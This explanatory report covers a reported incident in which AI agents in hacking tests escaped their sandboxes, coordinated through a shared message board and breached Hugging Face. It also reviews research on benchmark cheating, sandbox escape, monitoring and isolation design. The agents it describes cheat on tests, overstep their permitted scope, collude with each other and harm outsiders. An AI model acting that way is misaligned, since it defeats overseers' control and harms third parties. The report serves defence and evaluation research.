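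The pause rule may matter more than the faster notification. On June 27, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the run unless staff can show that nothing is wrong. The rule applies only if the monitor or the staff rate the alert as severe. OpenAI is also writing criteria for that rating, which will cover unauthorised coordination between agents, something nobody treated as urgent in June.

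Under these targets, a pause would come at best about an hour after the monitor detects a problem, compared with more than five and a half hours on July 19. An hour would still have been too slow to stop agents from posting Hugging Face's production credentials on the message board, which they did 26 minutes after a server disclosed them. But another 11 hours passed before an agent ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, so a pause on this schedule could have prevented most of the intrusion.

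False alarms could make the rule hard to keep. If a monitor wrongly raised a severe alert in one run out of every 1,000, a test with 20,000 agents would produce about 20 false alerts, and staff would have half an hour to disprove each one. False alarms are harder to avoid in hacking tests, because the monitor has to distinguish attacks on the permitted target from attacks on any other system. If staff had to pause important research too often, they might be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

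### Would the new monitor have caught the attack?

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have detected the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". That timing is plausible. If the breach began when a server returned its private settings at 04:38 UTC on July 11, the monitor would have had to page the team before 04:38 on July 10. Agents had regained internet access more than two days before that deadline. By the deadline, they had also started the message board, broken out of two containers and taken over the CyberGym application. The monitor could have missed several of these events and still paged the team in time.

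The claim is weaker evidence of how well the monitor works in general. OpenAI used what it learned from investigating the incident to make the monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour, so its success on the same incident is unsurprising. OpenAI does not describe how it tested the claim or give a false-alarm rate. The rate matters because a monitor that flagged every hacking test would also have caught this one.

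A page sent just over a day before the breach would also have come too late for some outsiders. Agents first ran code in the CyberGym application at 08:30 on July 9, about 20 hours before the latest time the page could have been sent under OpenAI's claim. An earlier page might have protected the application's owner, but the claim doesn't establish that one would have been sent.

Paging the on-call staff might not have stopped the agents either. The alert on June 27 reached the right people, who identified the run and left it going. OpenAI could learn more by testing the monitor on incidents that the monitor's developers have not seen, mixed with ordinary hacking tests, and timing how long the on-call staff take to stop the runs that need stopping.

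## How can answers be kept out of an agent's reach?

Besides monitoring for agents that read an answer key, testers can build the test so that the agent can't reach the answers or tamper with the scorer. Many popular benchmarks don't prevent this. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten of them with BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to search a benchmark's code for flaws and then prove them by scoring as highly as possible without solving any tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

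These results describe what a determined attacker could do after reading the benchmark's code. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without showing them the scorers' code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

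### A checklist for test designers

The BenchJack paper sorts the flaws into eight classes and gives benchmark designers a checklist of 30 questions. The table lists advice from the checklist for each class.

| Flaw | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scorer share an environment | Run the scorer outside the agent's container, and copy the agent's work out before examining it |
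| The answers come with the task | Keep reference answers and scoring criteria out of the agent's files |
| The scorer runs the agent's answer as code | Treat the answer as data and check it against a fixed format |
| An AI judge can take instructions from the answer | Mark off the agent's text clearly, and cross-check the judge with fixed rules |
| Text matching is too loose | Require exact or near-exact matches for short answers, and try the matcher on wrong ones |
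| The scoring logic has gaps | Run an agent that submits nothing; any task on which it scores above zero is faulty |
| The scorer accepts results that the agent could have written | Make scoring files read-only, and check that they are unchanged before use |
| The agent has needless permissions | Grant only what each task requires |

Gaps in the scoring logic were common, but an attacker usually had to exploit them task by task. A shared environment was a less common flaw that tended to expose every task in the benchmark at once.

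After a coding agent patched each benchmark, BenchJack's original exploit almost always stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, it often found another. The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues conclude that a patch can't fix a design in which the agent and the scorer run together.

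Further rounds of attack and repair worked well on four benchmarks with better designs, where the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly all to under 10% after three rounds. By then, BenchJack found no exploitable tasks in WebArena, a test of web navigation, or OSWorld, a test of desktop computing, though a stronger attacker might.

### How SplitBench separates the agent from the answers

Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench so that an agent can't forge a pass even if its code takes over the environment where the tests run. With the invented task of repairing a date library, SplitBench would work like this:

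1. The agent repairs the library in its own environment, which contains only public materials. When it finishes, SplitBench shuts that environment down, along with any programs the agent left running.
2. SplitBench compares the agent's files with the originals. It copies out only the files that changed within an allowed area, in this case the library's source code. Test files are outside that area, so any changes to them stay behind.
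3. SplitBench adds the changed files to a fresh copy of the original environment, which has no network access.
4. In the fresh environment, a small program called an adapter gives the library test inputs, such as Monday 26 February and Friday 1 March 2024, and returns the library's output.
5. A scorer outside the fresh environment, called the Oracle, compares the output with the expected answer, 5.

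The expected answers never enter an environment that the agent's code can control. The code could still report that every test had passed, but the Oracle generally ignores such reports and checks the values the code returns. To forge a pass, the code would have to return the right number of days for dates it first receives during scoring, which amounts to solving the task if the tests are thorough.

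SplitBench runs each test, or group of related tests, in its own fresh environment, so nothing that one leaves behind can affect another. The scoring code can be public, since only the hidden test data and the random seed for any generated inputs have to stay secret.

### How well SplitBench worked, and what it cost

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, and succeeded with 180. They left out 14 of the other 22 because SplitBench cannot score certain kinds of task, such as those that end in a running service, need special privileges or set a speed target.

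AI agents did the conversions, with one rewriting a task's scoring and another reviewing it for faults. The reviewer found faults in 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them. The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices. All 180 would have cost about $3,000, not counting later revisions or the agents that coordinated the work.

To check that the converted tasks still measured the same thing, the researchers had two models attempt them and scored the same files with both SplitBench and the original scorer. The results matched in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original scorer had counted crashed tests as passes. In another 12, the agent had changed or added test files, which SplitBench ignores. The models took about as long as before and passed about as many tasks. The main drawbacks are therefore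 the conversion work and the tasks that SplitBench can't handle.

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the tasks without solving them. When the model could read the scoring code but not the hidden data, it completed 168 attempts, and SplitBench rejected 126 of them (75%). When it had only a general description of SplitBench, it completed 139, and SplitBench rejected 117 (84%).

None of the 64 successful attacks used a flaw in SplitBench itself. Forty-seven exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks. One such test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the agent's answer file, so a file listing every number below ten million passed. Another 12 attacks relied on answers that were already public, three faked the feature the task asked for, and two exploited errors in the conversion.

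This is good evidence for the separation itself, but the researchers had told the model not to try to escape its container or attack the network controls. Without that instruction, the model's safeguards stopped it from working on the attack. SplitBench also rejected all 429 attacks that the converting agents wrote, 230 of which succeeded against the original scorers. That result is weaker evidence because the researchers accepted a conversion only if it rejected those attacks.

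The separation is also incomplete in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks. To check that existing features still work, those tasks accept a pass or fail result reported from inside the environment that the agent's code controls. A forged report isn't enough to pass the task, because SplitBench still checks the new feature by its output.

### What a separate scorer leaves open

A separate scorer gives less protection if it runs the agent's code and decides the result in the same place. Zeng and colleagues automatically moved the scorers of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into separate environments, then repeatedly used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to find and repair the remaining flaws. The table shows the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 succeeded at each stage when asked to cheat.

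| What Opus 5 had | Original tasks | Separate scorer | After repairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Published examples of cheating | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The scorer's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the scorer to a separate environment stopped most attacks based on published examples, but hardly hindered a model that could read the scorer's code. In one task, the separate environment still received the agent's whole project folder, including tests the agent could have replaced. The repair process limited the transfer to the file that needed fixing.

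Opus 5's 63.1% success rate can't be compared directly with the 25% for attacks on SplitBench, because the models and tasks differed. The attacker in the SplitBench study also had no access to the expected answers.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that passed tasks in Terminal-Bench 3, a later version of the benchmark, by cheating even though the scorer was isolated. One agent had to prove a theorem, and its submission disabled a check that the scorer relied on. The other had to match telecom records that referred to the same entity. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Its submission was correct, so comparing it with the right answers could not have exposed the cheating.

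Zheng and colleagues also analysed how well six common isolation measures protect against seven kinds of weakness. Scoring in a separate environment removed most of the exposure to four of the weaknesses. None of the six measures helped with scorers that treat their own errors as passes, or with tests that fail to capture what the task is meant to measure.

### Building a task without leaving the answer behind

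Separation can't protect an answer if the task's builder leaves it among the agent's files. Some earlier leaks came from version histories and a forgotten configuration file. When AI agents build the tasks, DeepSeek gives builders and tested agents separate accounts, and cleans up before saving each template.

Huang and colleagues add that an internal platform checks the quality of the finished environments, and that the restrictions on logs and internal channels apply even to an agent with administrator rights inside its sandbox. They tested the sandbox system's speed and efficiency but did not measure how many leaks these precautions prevent.

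Cleaning up works only if the builder knows what to remove. While converting a chess task for SplitBench, an agent wrote the expected answer in a comment in the scoring code. The reviewing agent missed it, but the attacker that could read the code found it. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person review every conversion unless the tester runs a campaign of attacks like theirs. Copying only approved files into an environment is also safer than deleting known leftovers, because it keeps out files that nobody thought about.

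### Checking that a task can be solved

Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat before the Hugging Face attack had impossible tasks, so testers have good reason to find such tasks first. The simplest check is to run the reference solution, which should pass, and an empty submission, which should fail. Houlamy and colleagues found that the reference solutions for two of the 202 tasks failed those tasks' own tests.

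A single run can miss tests whose results vary between runs. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, built a benchmark in which agents write software tests. They kept a task only if the developers' original test passed three times. The same test also had to fail to pass three times after they removed the code that made it work.

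A reference solution may pass even if an agent couldn't reach it from the instructions. So after each repair, Zeng and colleagues asked a fresh agent to solve the task without seeing the reference solution or the scorer's code. They also reran known honest solutions and checked whether the repair had changed what the task required.

In an experiment with a single round of repairs, Opus 5's success rate when it worked honestly fell from 94.4% to 83.0% without these checks, but only to 93.8% with them. But the checks also rejected some repairs that would have blocked cheating. When Opus 5 could read the scorer's code, its attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time with the checks and 72.5% without them.

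Neither a reference solution nor a trial by another agent settles whether the hardest tests can be solved. If the agent fails, the task may be impossible or just too difficult for it. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by using only tasks that Luna could solve. ExploitGym's maintainers could not do the same, because they wanted to measure the limits of the strongest models and did not have a working attack for every task.

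### Letting the agent report a broken task

Some broken tasks will pass every check, so agents also need a permitted way to report them. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests. The models cheated in 23.6% of runs, by writing in the expected answers or changing the test files. A tool for reporting faults reduced the rate to 15.0%, a written policy against cheating reduced it to 9.7%, and the two together reduced it to 5.3%.

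Six of the eight models never cheated when they had both the tool and the policy. The other two, both Gemini models, still cheated, and one of them cheated more often with either measure alone than with neither. The combination did not noticeably change how many problems the models solved. Adding a single sentence against cheating to the prompt was less effective and left the cheating rate at 16.9%.

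The reports also helped find faults, with 99.4% of them identifying a real one. But the models had the tool only on faulty problems, so the experiment can't show how often they would report a sound task as broken. Gomez also left out six models that rarely cheated in an initial screening, so the reductions apply to models already prone to cheating.

The effect varied between models in an earlier experiment too. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found that letting models ask for human review cut o3's cheating from 49% to 12%, a drop almost as large as GPT-5's, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

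An agent trying to score well gains little by reporting a broken task if the report counts as a failure. According to Gomez, OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face incident listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns. OpenAI proposes to reward agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

### Private tests and new tasks

Separating the scorer from the agent cannot hide answers that are on the web, and the model may also have seen them in training. A tester can instead write new tests and keep them private, as Dhuri (2026) did in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a study of four coding agents working on small programs. Dhuri wrote the tests before the first run, stored them where the agents couldn't read them, and recorded a digital fingerprint of them that would reveal any later change.

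Hidden tests can be unfair to an agent that interprets the instructions differently from their author. In one part of Dhuri's study, the agents received a page of rules, two of which conflicted on the tasks they were given. OpenAI's Codex followed one of these rules, but the hidden tests were based on the other. Its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, although it passed its own tests.

Agents lose useful feedback when they can't see the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores, but some agents still cheated, for example by writing code that worked only for the tested inputs.

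New test inputs make memorised answers less useful. In the date library example, the tester could generate different pairs of dates for every run, so remembering the answer 5 would not help. But an agent that copied the maintainers' published repair would still pass on any new dates. To measure whether the agent can work out a repair itself, the tester would need a bug whose solution is not public.

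### Screening for hidden files

Searching the transcripts can reveal whether an agent reached files it was not supposed to see. Dhuri searched 807 records for the locations of the hidden tests and reference solutions. The search flagged six records, but in none of them had the agent read those files. In three, the agent had given its own test a similar name. In the other three, the agent had listed the programs running in its container, which revealed some details of the study's design.

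Such a screen finds only what its designer thinks to search for. Dhuri's harness had also mistakenly given every agent access keys for four AI companies' services, and one agent printed all four. A search for the locations of the hidden tests could not have found the keys.

Qi and colleagues searched their transcripts for access to files derived from the correct tests, then repeated the affected runs in a more secure sandbox. They had set in advance the rule for which runs to repeat, so they could not choose them based on the scores.

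Testers can also plant a hidden solution file in the environment and use software to flag any agent that reads it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adapts this method from Roth and colleagues, who used it in text-based games. Nobody has to judge the agent's intentions from a transcript, but the method detects only the kinds of cheating that the designers prepared for.

Records from outside the agent's control can make screening more reliable. Zheng and colleagues used records from the test infrastructure to distinguish agents that had exploited a flaw from those that had only been exposed to it, and they were right 96% of the time. A detector that read only transcripts was right 36% of the time.

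### If the agent breaks out

Separating the agent from the scorer is useful even if the agent can break out of its container, because many agents cheat without breaking out. They use access that the benchmark gave them to alter tests, forge results or leave files that affect the scorer. Houlamy and colleagues point out that separation stops these methods, whereas a stronger sandbox would not.

How well SplitBench protects its answers after a break-out depends on how far the agent gets. An agent that becomes administrator of its own container still can't read the hidden answers, because they aren't stored in the container. If it reaches the internet, it can find published answers but not unpublished ones, and it may harm outsiders. If it takes control of the host, it can defeat SplitBench entirely, because the Oracle runs on that machine.

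SplitBench currently uses containers. Its security claims don't cover attacks on the isolation technology itself, such as the one OpenAI's agents used to take over a host on July 19. Its design would also work with virtual machines, and a tester could go further and run the Oracle on a separate computer.

SplitBench's approach would have addressed only part of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. If each flag had depended on a random secret outside their reach, the agents could not have predicted the flags from the method alone.

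The agents also sought the scorer's code. Testers who use SplitBench can publish that code, which would remove one reason to steal it. But publishing it also helps attackers, whose attacks on SplitBench succeeded 25% of the time with the code and 16% without it. Changing the scorer also would not have made the impossible tasks solvable or closed the package mirror's connection to the internet.

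## How can a sandbox limit the damage when one of its barriers fails?

Keeping the answers elsewhere protects a test's score, but an agent that gets out can still harm people unconnected to the test. How much harm it does depends on which barriers remain after the first one fails.

Abdelnabi and colleagues say a test environment should be more secure than the target. This is hard to achieve with ExploitGym because many of its tasks involve attacking the Linux kernel, the same software that keeps an agent inside an ordinary Linux container. An agent that can solve those tasks may also be able to escape such a container.

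### The model's restraint and the sandbox's design

According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, current benchmarks rely almost entirely on the model's own restraint rather than on the design of the environment. They consider this a mistake in hacking tests, because the ability being tested is also the ability needed to cheat. They recommend hardware-enforced isolation and separate access rights for the agent and the answers. Because any sandbox may have flaws, they also want testers to keep attacking their own sandboxes with the kind of agents the sandboxes are meant to contain.

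Restraint is still useful because it reduces the number of agents that try to leave the sandbox. In OpenAI's early experiments, the harness and system prompt from its products could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. But agents running the same model may abandon their restraint together, as most of the message board's established users did when they joined the attack on Hugging Face. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still caused harm at what the company calls "concerning rates".

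### Why cutting off the internet was not enough

OpenAI designed its research sandboxes to give each agent a usable computer while controlling the network connection separately from the container. On July 9, this separation let the network controls block an agent that had broken out of its container. But the agent could still use the package mirror, so the mirror's flawed software was the only remaining barrier between it and the outside world.

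Many sandboxes shared the mirror, and until early July they also shared a credential for it, so one flaw could open a way out of all of them.

An agent can also use a shared service to attack other systems that rely on it. The mirror stored copies of the container images that OpenAI's systems use to start new environments. OpenAI confirmed that agents had replaced the stored copy of a trusted CyberGym image with their own version. Any system that later requested the original could have started the agents' version, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

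OpenAI had a second service for tasks that needed web content, which was supposed to fetch pages under central controls. It also let agents send data, and some used this to run a program on Hugging Face in May. A service that only returned stored pages would have blocked this.

### Virtual machines and a second network layer

On July 20, OpenAI required all its research sandboxes to run in small virtual machines and at first denied them any outbound access. It later removed the mirror from the sandboxes.

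Giving each sandbox its own virtual machine limits the damage from an attack on the kernel. If an agent crashes a kernel that many containers share, all of them stop, but a kernel crash inside a virtual machine normally stops only that sandbox.

An agent may still take over its virtual machine, as two of OpenAI's agents did on July 9, and then change any network rules enforced inside it. OpenAI's plan therefore puts network controls both at the sandbox and in the cluster's wider infrastructure. It also includes measures to prevent sandboxes and supporting services from changing their own network limits. Agents had done something similar on July 19, when they created public connection points to OpenAI's internal systems.

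DeepSeek also uses several controls, but they may be less independent. It restricts access to files and sockets (the channels through which programs exchange data) with AppArmor, a Linux security tool, and filters each sandbox's network traffic with small programs that run in the kernel. In a container, all these controls depend on the host's kernel, so one serious kernel flaw could defeat them all. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their access controls are not a general defence against destructive behaviour such as triggering kernel bugs. As a further barrier outside the sandbox, DeepSeek isolates the sandboxes' network from the trusted training servers, and a single service carries all requests between them.

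### Allowlists, credentials and shared services

An allowlist names the destinations that a sandbox may reach and blocks everything else. DeepSeek's training software sets one for each task. For example, it can let a task use the main Python package service while blocking the JavaScript one. The network filter checks the address, port and protocol of each connection. DeepSeek can change the list between stages of a task, so an agent might have access to a package service while it installs its tools, then lose it when it starts work.

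The filter does not check whether a download contains the answer. DeepSeek's agents installed newer releases of packages to look for finished code, and an agent may still be able to do this when its task legitimately needs packages. A mirror that holds only the approved versions for each task would prevent this but require more preparation.

Credentials also need limits on who can use them and for how long. If each agent has its own credential, the tester can see which agent made a request and cancel that agent's access without affecting the others. OpenAI stopped giving new research workloads the shared credential after the mirror's outage on July 4, but on July 9 agents obtained mirror access tokens that were valid for a year. A token that expired when the task ended would have been much less useful to later agents.

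Giving keys short lifetimes helps even if nobody notices a theft. The agents that regained administrator access to the mirror on July 19 used a key that others had stolen six days earlier. If OpenAI had been replacing that key every day, the stolen copy would probably have stopped working by then.

Any service that remains available to agents needs the same protection as the sandbox. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing such services so that none offers an easier way around the barriers. Its high-risk sandboxes are not allowed to access the internet, directly or through another system, except through a service that supplies stored web content for tasks that need it.

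### Stopping a test quickly

OpenAI's sandboxes now have an automatic stop as well as stronger barriers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models in environments without an internet connection and halts the work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a research workload to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists Control Room, a system introduced on November 9 for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

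The automatic stop probably matters more than the 35 seconds, because it doesn't depend on staff deciding to act. OpenAI's staff took hours to begin stopping the runs on July 19, and in June they chose to let one run continue.

It could also have worked in time, because agents regained internet access more than three days before they obtained private settings from a Hugging Face server. But they connected through the mirror, so a monitor that watched only the sandboxes' own connections would have missed them.

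OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys designed to reveal an intruder. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend a similar method for benchmarks: testers hide random values where an agent has no legitimate reason to look. An agent that reproduces one of these values has accessed something it should not have.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. If the agent has posted a stolen credential on a public site, the owner still has to cancel that credential.

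### Three barriers and 10,000 attempts

Independent barriers make it less likely that an agent will escape a sandbox, but a large test involves more attempts to get past them. Suppose a sandbox has a container, a virtual machine and network controls, and each fails in 5% of attempts, independently of the others. All three would fail together in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 of attempts, or one in 8,000.

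A tester who ran a few dozen agents would probably never see a break-out. But over 10,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 8,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one break-out is 1 − 0.999875¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 71%. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in its July runs, although most of them probably never tried to get out.

Small improvements to every barrier have a large combined effect:

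| Failure rate of each barrier | All three fail in one attempt | At least one break-out in 10,000 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.0125% | 71% |
| 2% | 0.0008% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 1% |

Reducing the number of attempts also makes a break-out less likely. If better instructions or training cut attempts from 10,000 to 100, the chance of a break-out falls from 71% to about 1.2%, with each barrier still failing 5% of the time.

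These figures assume the barriers fail independently, and a shared service can break that assumption. Suppose the tester adds a package mirror that lets the agent past all three barriers in 1% of attempts. The share of attempts that succeed rises about 80-fold, from 0.0125% to about 1%. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one break-out rises from 1.2% to 64%.

Agents can do even more damage when they share discoveries. Suppose 100 agents can exchange messages, and each has a 5% chance of finding a way past each of three barriers. The chance that at least one gets past the first is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. It tells the others, and all 100 can then work on the second barrier, and later the third. Because no single agent has to beat every barrier, the group has about a 98% chance of getting past all three. If the agents work alone, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1.2%.

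This calculation assumes that a trick found in one sandbox works in the others and that the agents have time to use it. OpenAI's sandboxes nearly met both conditions, because they shared a mirror and some agents could work for days.

Telling a model which flaw a container has does not always help it escape, though. When Marchand and colleagues did this in SandboxEscapeBench, Claude Opus 4.5's success on the harder tasks roughly doubled. GPT-5 found solutions sooner with the hint, but with a larger budget it did about as well without it.

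### What models can do when told to escape

The 5% failure rate is invented, and no published test measures how often a well-built sandbox fails. SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026, provides some evidence about the container barrier.

The agent usually has administrator rights inside its container, and the flag is in the virtual machine that hosts the container. Each of the 18 tasks has a deliberate weakness. Four are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the software that runs an individual container or in its settings, and six are in the kernel.

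In the original tests, the best models reliably escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes that a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs at the middle level of difficulty, and no model solved any task at the two hardest levels.

Marchand and colleagues soon ran newer models and raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per run to 100 million. The table's rates for the last four models are calculated from failure counts, based on five runs at each of the 18 tasks.

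| Model | Token limit | Approximate share of runs in which it escaped |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

The larger limit may account for part of the improvement. But the rates may understate what the newer models can do, because agents often crashed their own sandboxes. Every failed run by Mythos Preview included such a crash. In an ordinary container, a kernel crash could also have stopped other people's work.

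Marchand and colleagues' update does not include GPT-5.6 Sol or OpenAI's internal research model, the two models in the Hugging Face attack. The benchmark may also be too easy for newer models, because Mythos Preview had already solved every task at least once. AISI has kept a private set of tests for its own use, according to its paper *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*

The scores measure agents' ability to escape, not their inclination to, in containers with known weaknesses and almost no monitoring. An agent that scores 84% would do worse against a carefully configured container with no known flaws, though it might find a previously unknown flaw. The benchmark does not test escape from the outer virtual machine.

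A tester could estimate a sandbox's strength by paying to have agents attack it. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest setting a budget, such as $10,000, and treating the sandbox as effectively secure if agents cannot break it for that amount. Many of the original SandboxEscapeBench runs cost about $1, so $10,000 could pay for around 10,000 short attempts. But a large test may give its agents a far bigger budget, and so more chance to find a flaw than the attackers had in the trial.

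OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes a trial of this kind with its strongest models and a large amount of computing power. OpenAI sorts its attacking agents' findings into three groups: escaping hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet, and communicating between isolated tasks. All three had played a part in the July incident, so they were worth testing. Repeating the trial is important because any change to the environment could introduce a new flaw.

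### What an agent can learn from inside

An agent can collect useful information before it breaks any barrier. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. AISI put OpenClaw in a sandbox that was meant to connect only to internal services that gave it access to language models. AISI then asked it to find out how and why it was there.

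The agent identified AISI from names in its network settings and worked out an employee's full name from a username. It also identified the cloud provider and some of the hardware, and learned how the sandbox sent requests to the language models. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand models AISI had customised, and the agent used these names to build an accurate timeline of the institute's research.

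AISI tried to hide more after each round, but the agent kept finding new ways to recover the same information. When AISI added an intermediary to conceal its internal addresses, the agent bypassed it by connecting directly and found AISI's name in security certificates.

The agent was following instructions and did not escape. But an agent trying to escape could use a map of the internal systems to choose a target, or an employee's name to deceive someone. The information could also reach outsiders if an agent included it in requests to a website.

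The agent also concluded that it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. Removing every clue may not help, because an unusually empty computer is itself a sign of a test. Testers can still remove employees' names and lists of past projects, which few tasks need.

### What stronger isolation costs

Some security experts think models with the strongest hacking skills may need air-gapped tests, which have no connection to outside networks, according to *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026). An air gap would remove the route that OpenAI's agents used. But the model usually runs on different machines from its sandbox, so those machines would have to be inside the closed network too. Staff would also need another way to bring in software and take out results.

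Virtual machines need more hardware than containers. Huang and colleagues report that one DeepSeek machine can hold up to 3,200 containers but only 800 small virtual machines. One unit of the platform has about 160 machines and runs about 380,000 sandboxes at once at its peak. At maximum density, that many sandboxes would fill 119 machines as containers or 475 as virtual machines. DeepSeek therefore uses containers for most software tasks and virtual machines for more sensitive ones, such as security tests. This saves money, but DeepSeek must correctly predict which agents will be dangerous.

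The new safeguards have also slowed OpenAI's research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company stopped some of its training after the Hugging Face incident while it introduced new protocols. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI also paused because test results on August 7 had left it unable to rule out that its unreleased Astra model posed a critical hacking risk. The pause was therefore only partly due to rebuilding the sandboxes. The 20% in the title is the extra computing power for expanded monitoring, not for the sandboxes themselves. Safe testing needs that monitoring too, because OpenAI concluded, according to EconoTimes, that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

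Isolation can make a test less realistic. AISI often needs agents to read documentation, use code repositories or respond to hostile content on the web, and it doesn't control the services they contact. A stored copy of the web works for many of these tasks, but it may be out of date, and an agent can't use it to log in or send a message. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider testing agents on live systems, which would keep a benchmark current but could damage those systems. They suggest combining a fixed set of controlled tasks with a smaller set that changes as new flaws become public.

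Cutting off the internet can also make a task impossible, as it did with OpenAI's spreadsheet task in May. A missing connection is one of the things that led OpenAI's models to probe their surroundings, so a tester who closes a connection without checking which tasks need it may strengthen the sandbox's barriers but prompt more agents to try to get past them.

### Letting outsiders check the permissions

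A developer will struggle to find gaps that its own staff have overlooked. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent assessors employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. One of its three priorities is the security controls and permissions that limit the developer's internal agents.

The assessors would examine how the developer decides which agents need a sandbox, and whether staff follow the policy. They would ask capable models to break out of the sandboxes that the developer uses daily, and measure how long an escape goes unnoticed. They would also check whether an agent could obtain credentials, data or computing power that its task did not require, and who approves requests for wider permissions. One proposed test checks whether an agent that takes over a package service can reach the internet,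 which is how OpenAI's agents got out.

Limited trials suggest that outsiders can find real gaps. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found that the systems missed the work of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts. But that trial covered monitoring, and Charnock and colleagues know of no outside trial of security controls and permissions.

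Developers have reasons to be cautious about letting outside assessors examine their sandboxes. Details of a sandbox's configuration could help an attacker, and assessors might see trade secrets or legally damaging information. Few organisations are qualified to assess sandboxes, and their findings may soon be out of date. Charnock and colleagues propose vetting assessors, supervising them on site and limiting what they can take away. They also want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Under their proposal, the developer could remove sensitive information from the report but not findings it disliked.

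OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would take part in a pilot. According to OpenAI's summary, the pilot covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The summary does not mention sandbox permissions, though safeguards could include them.

Barriers would be easier to assess if developers had to state what each one should prevent. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposes requiring structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run can continue. It hopes these will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. If such a document stated that no single compromised service could give an agent internet access, an assessor could test the claim by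 giving an attacking agent control of each service in turn.
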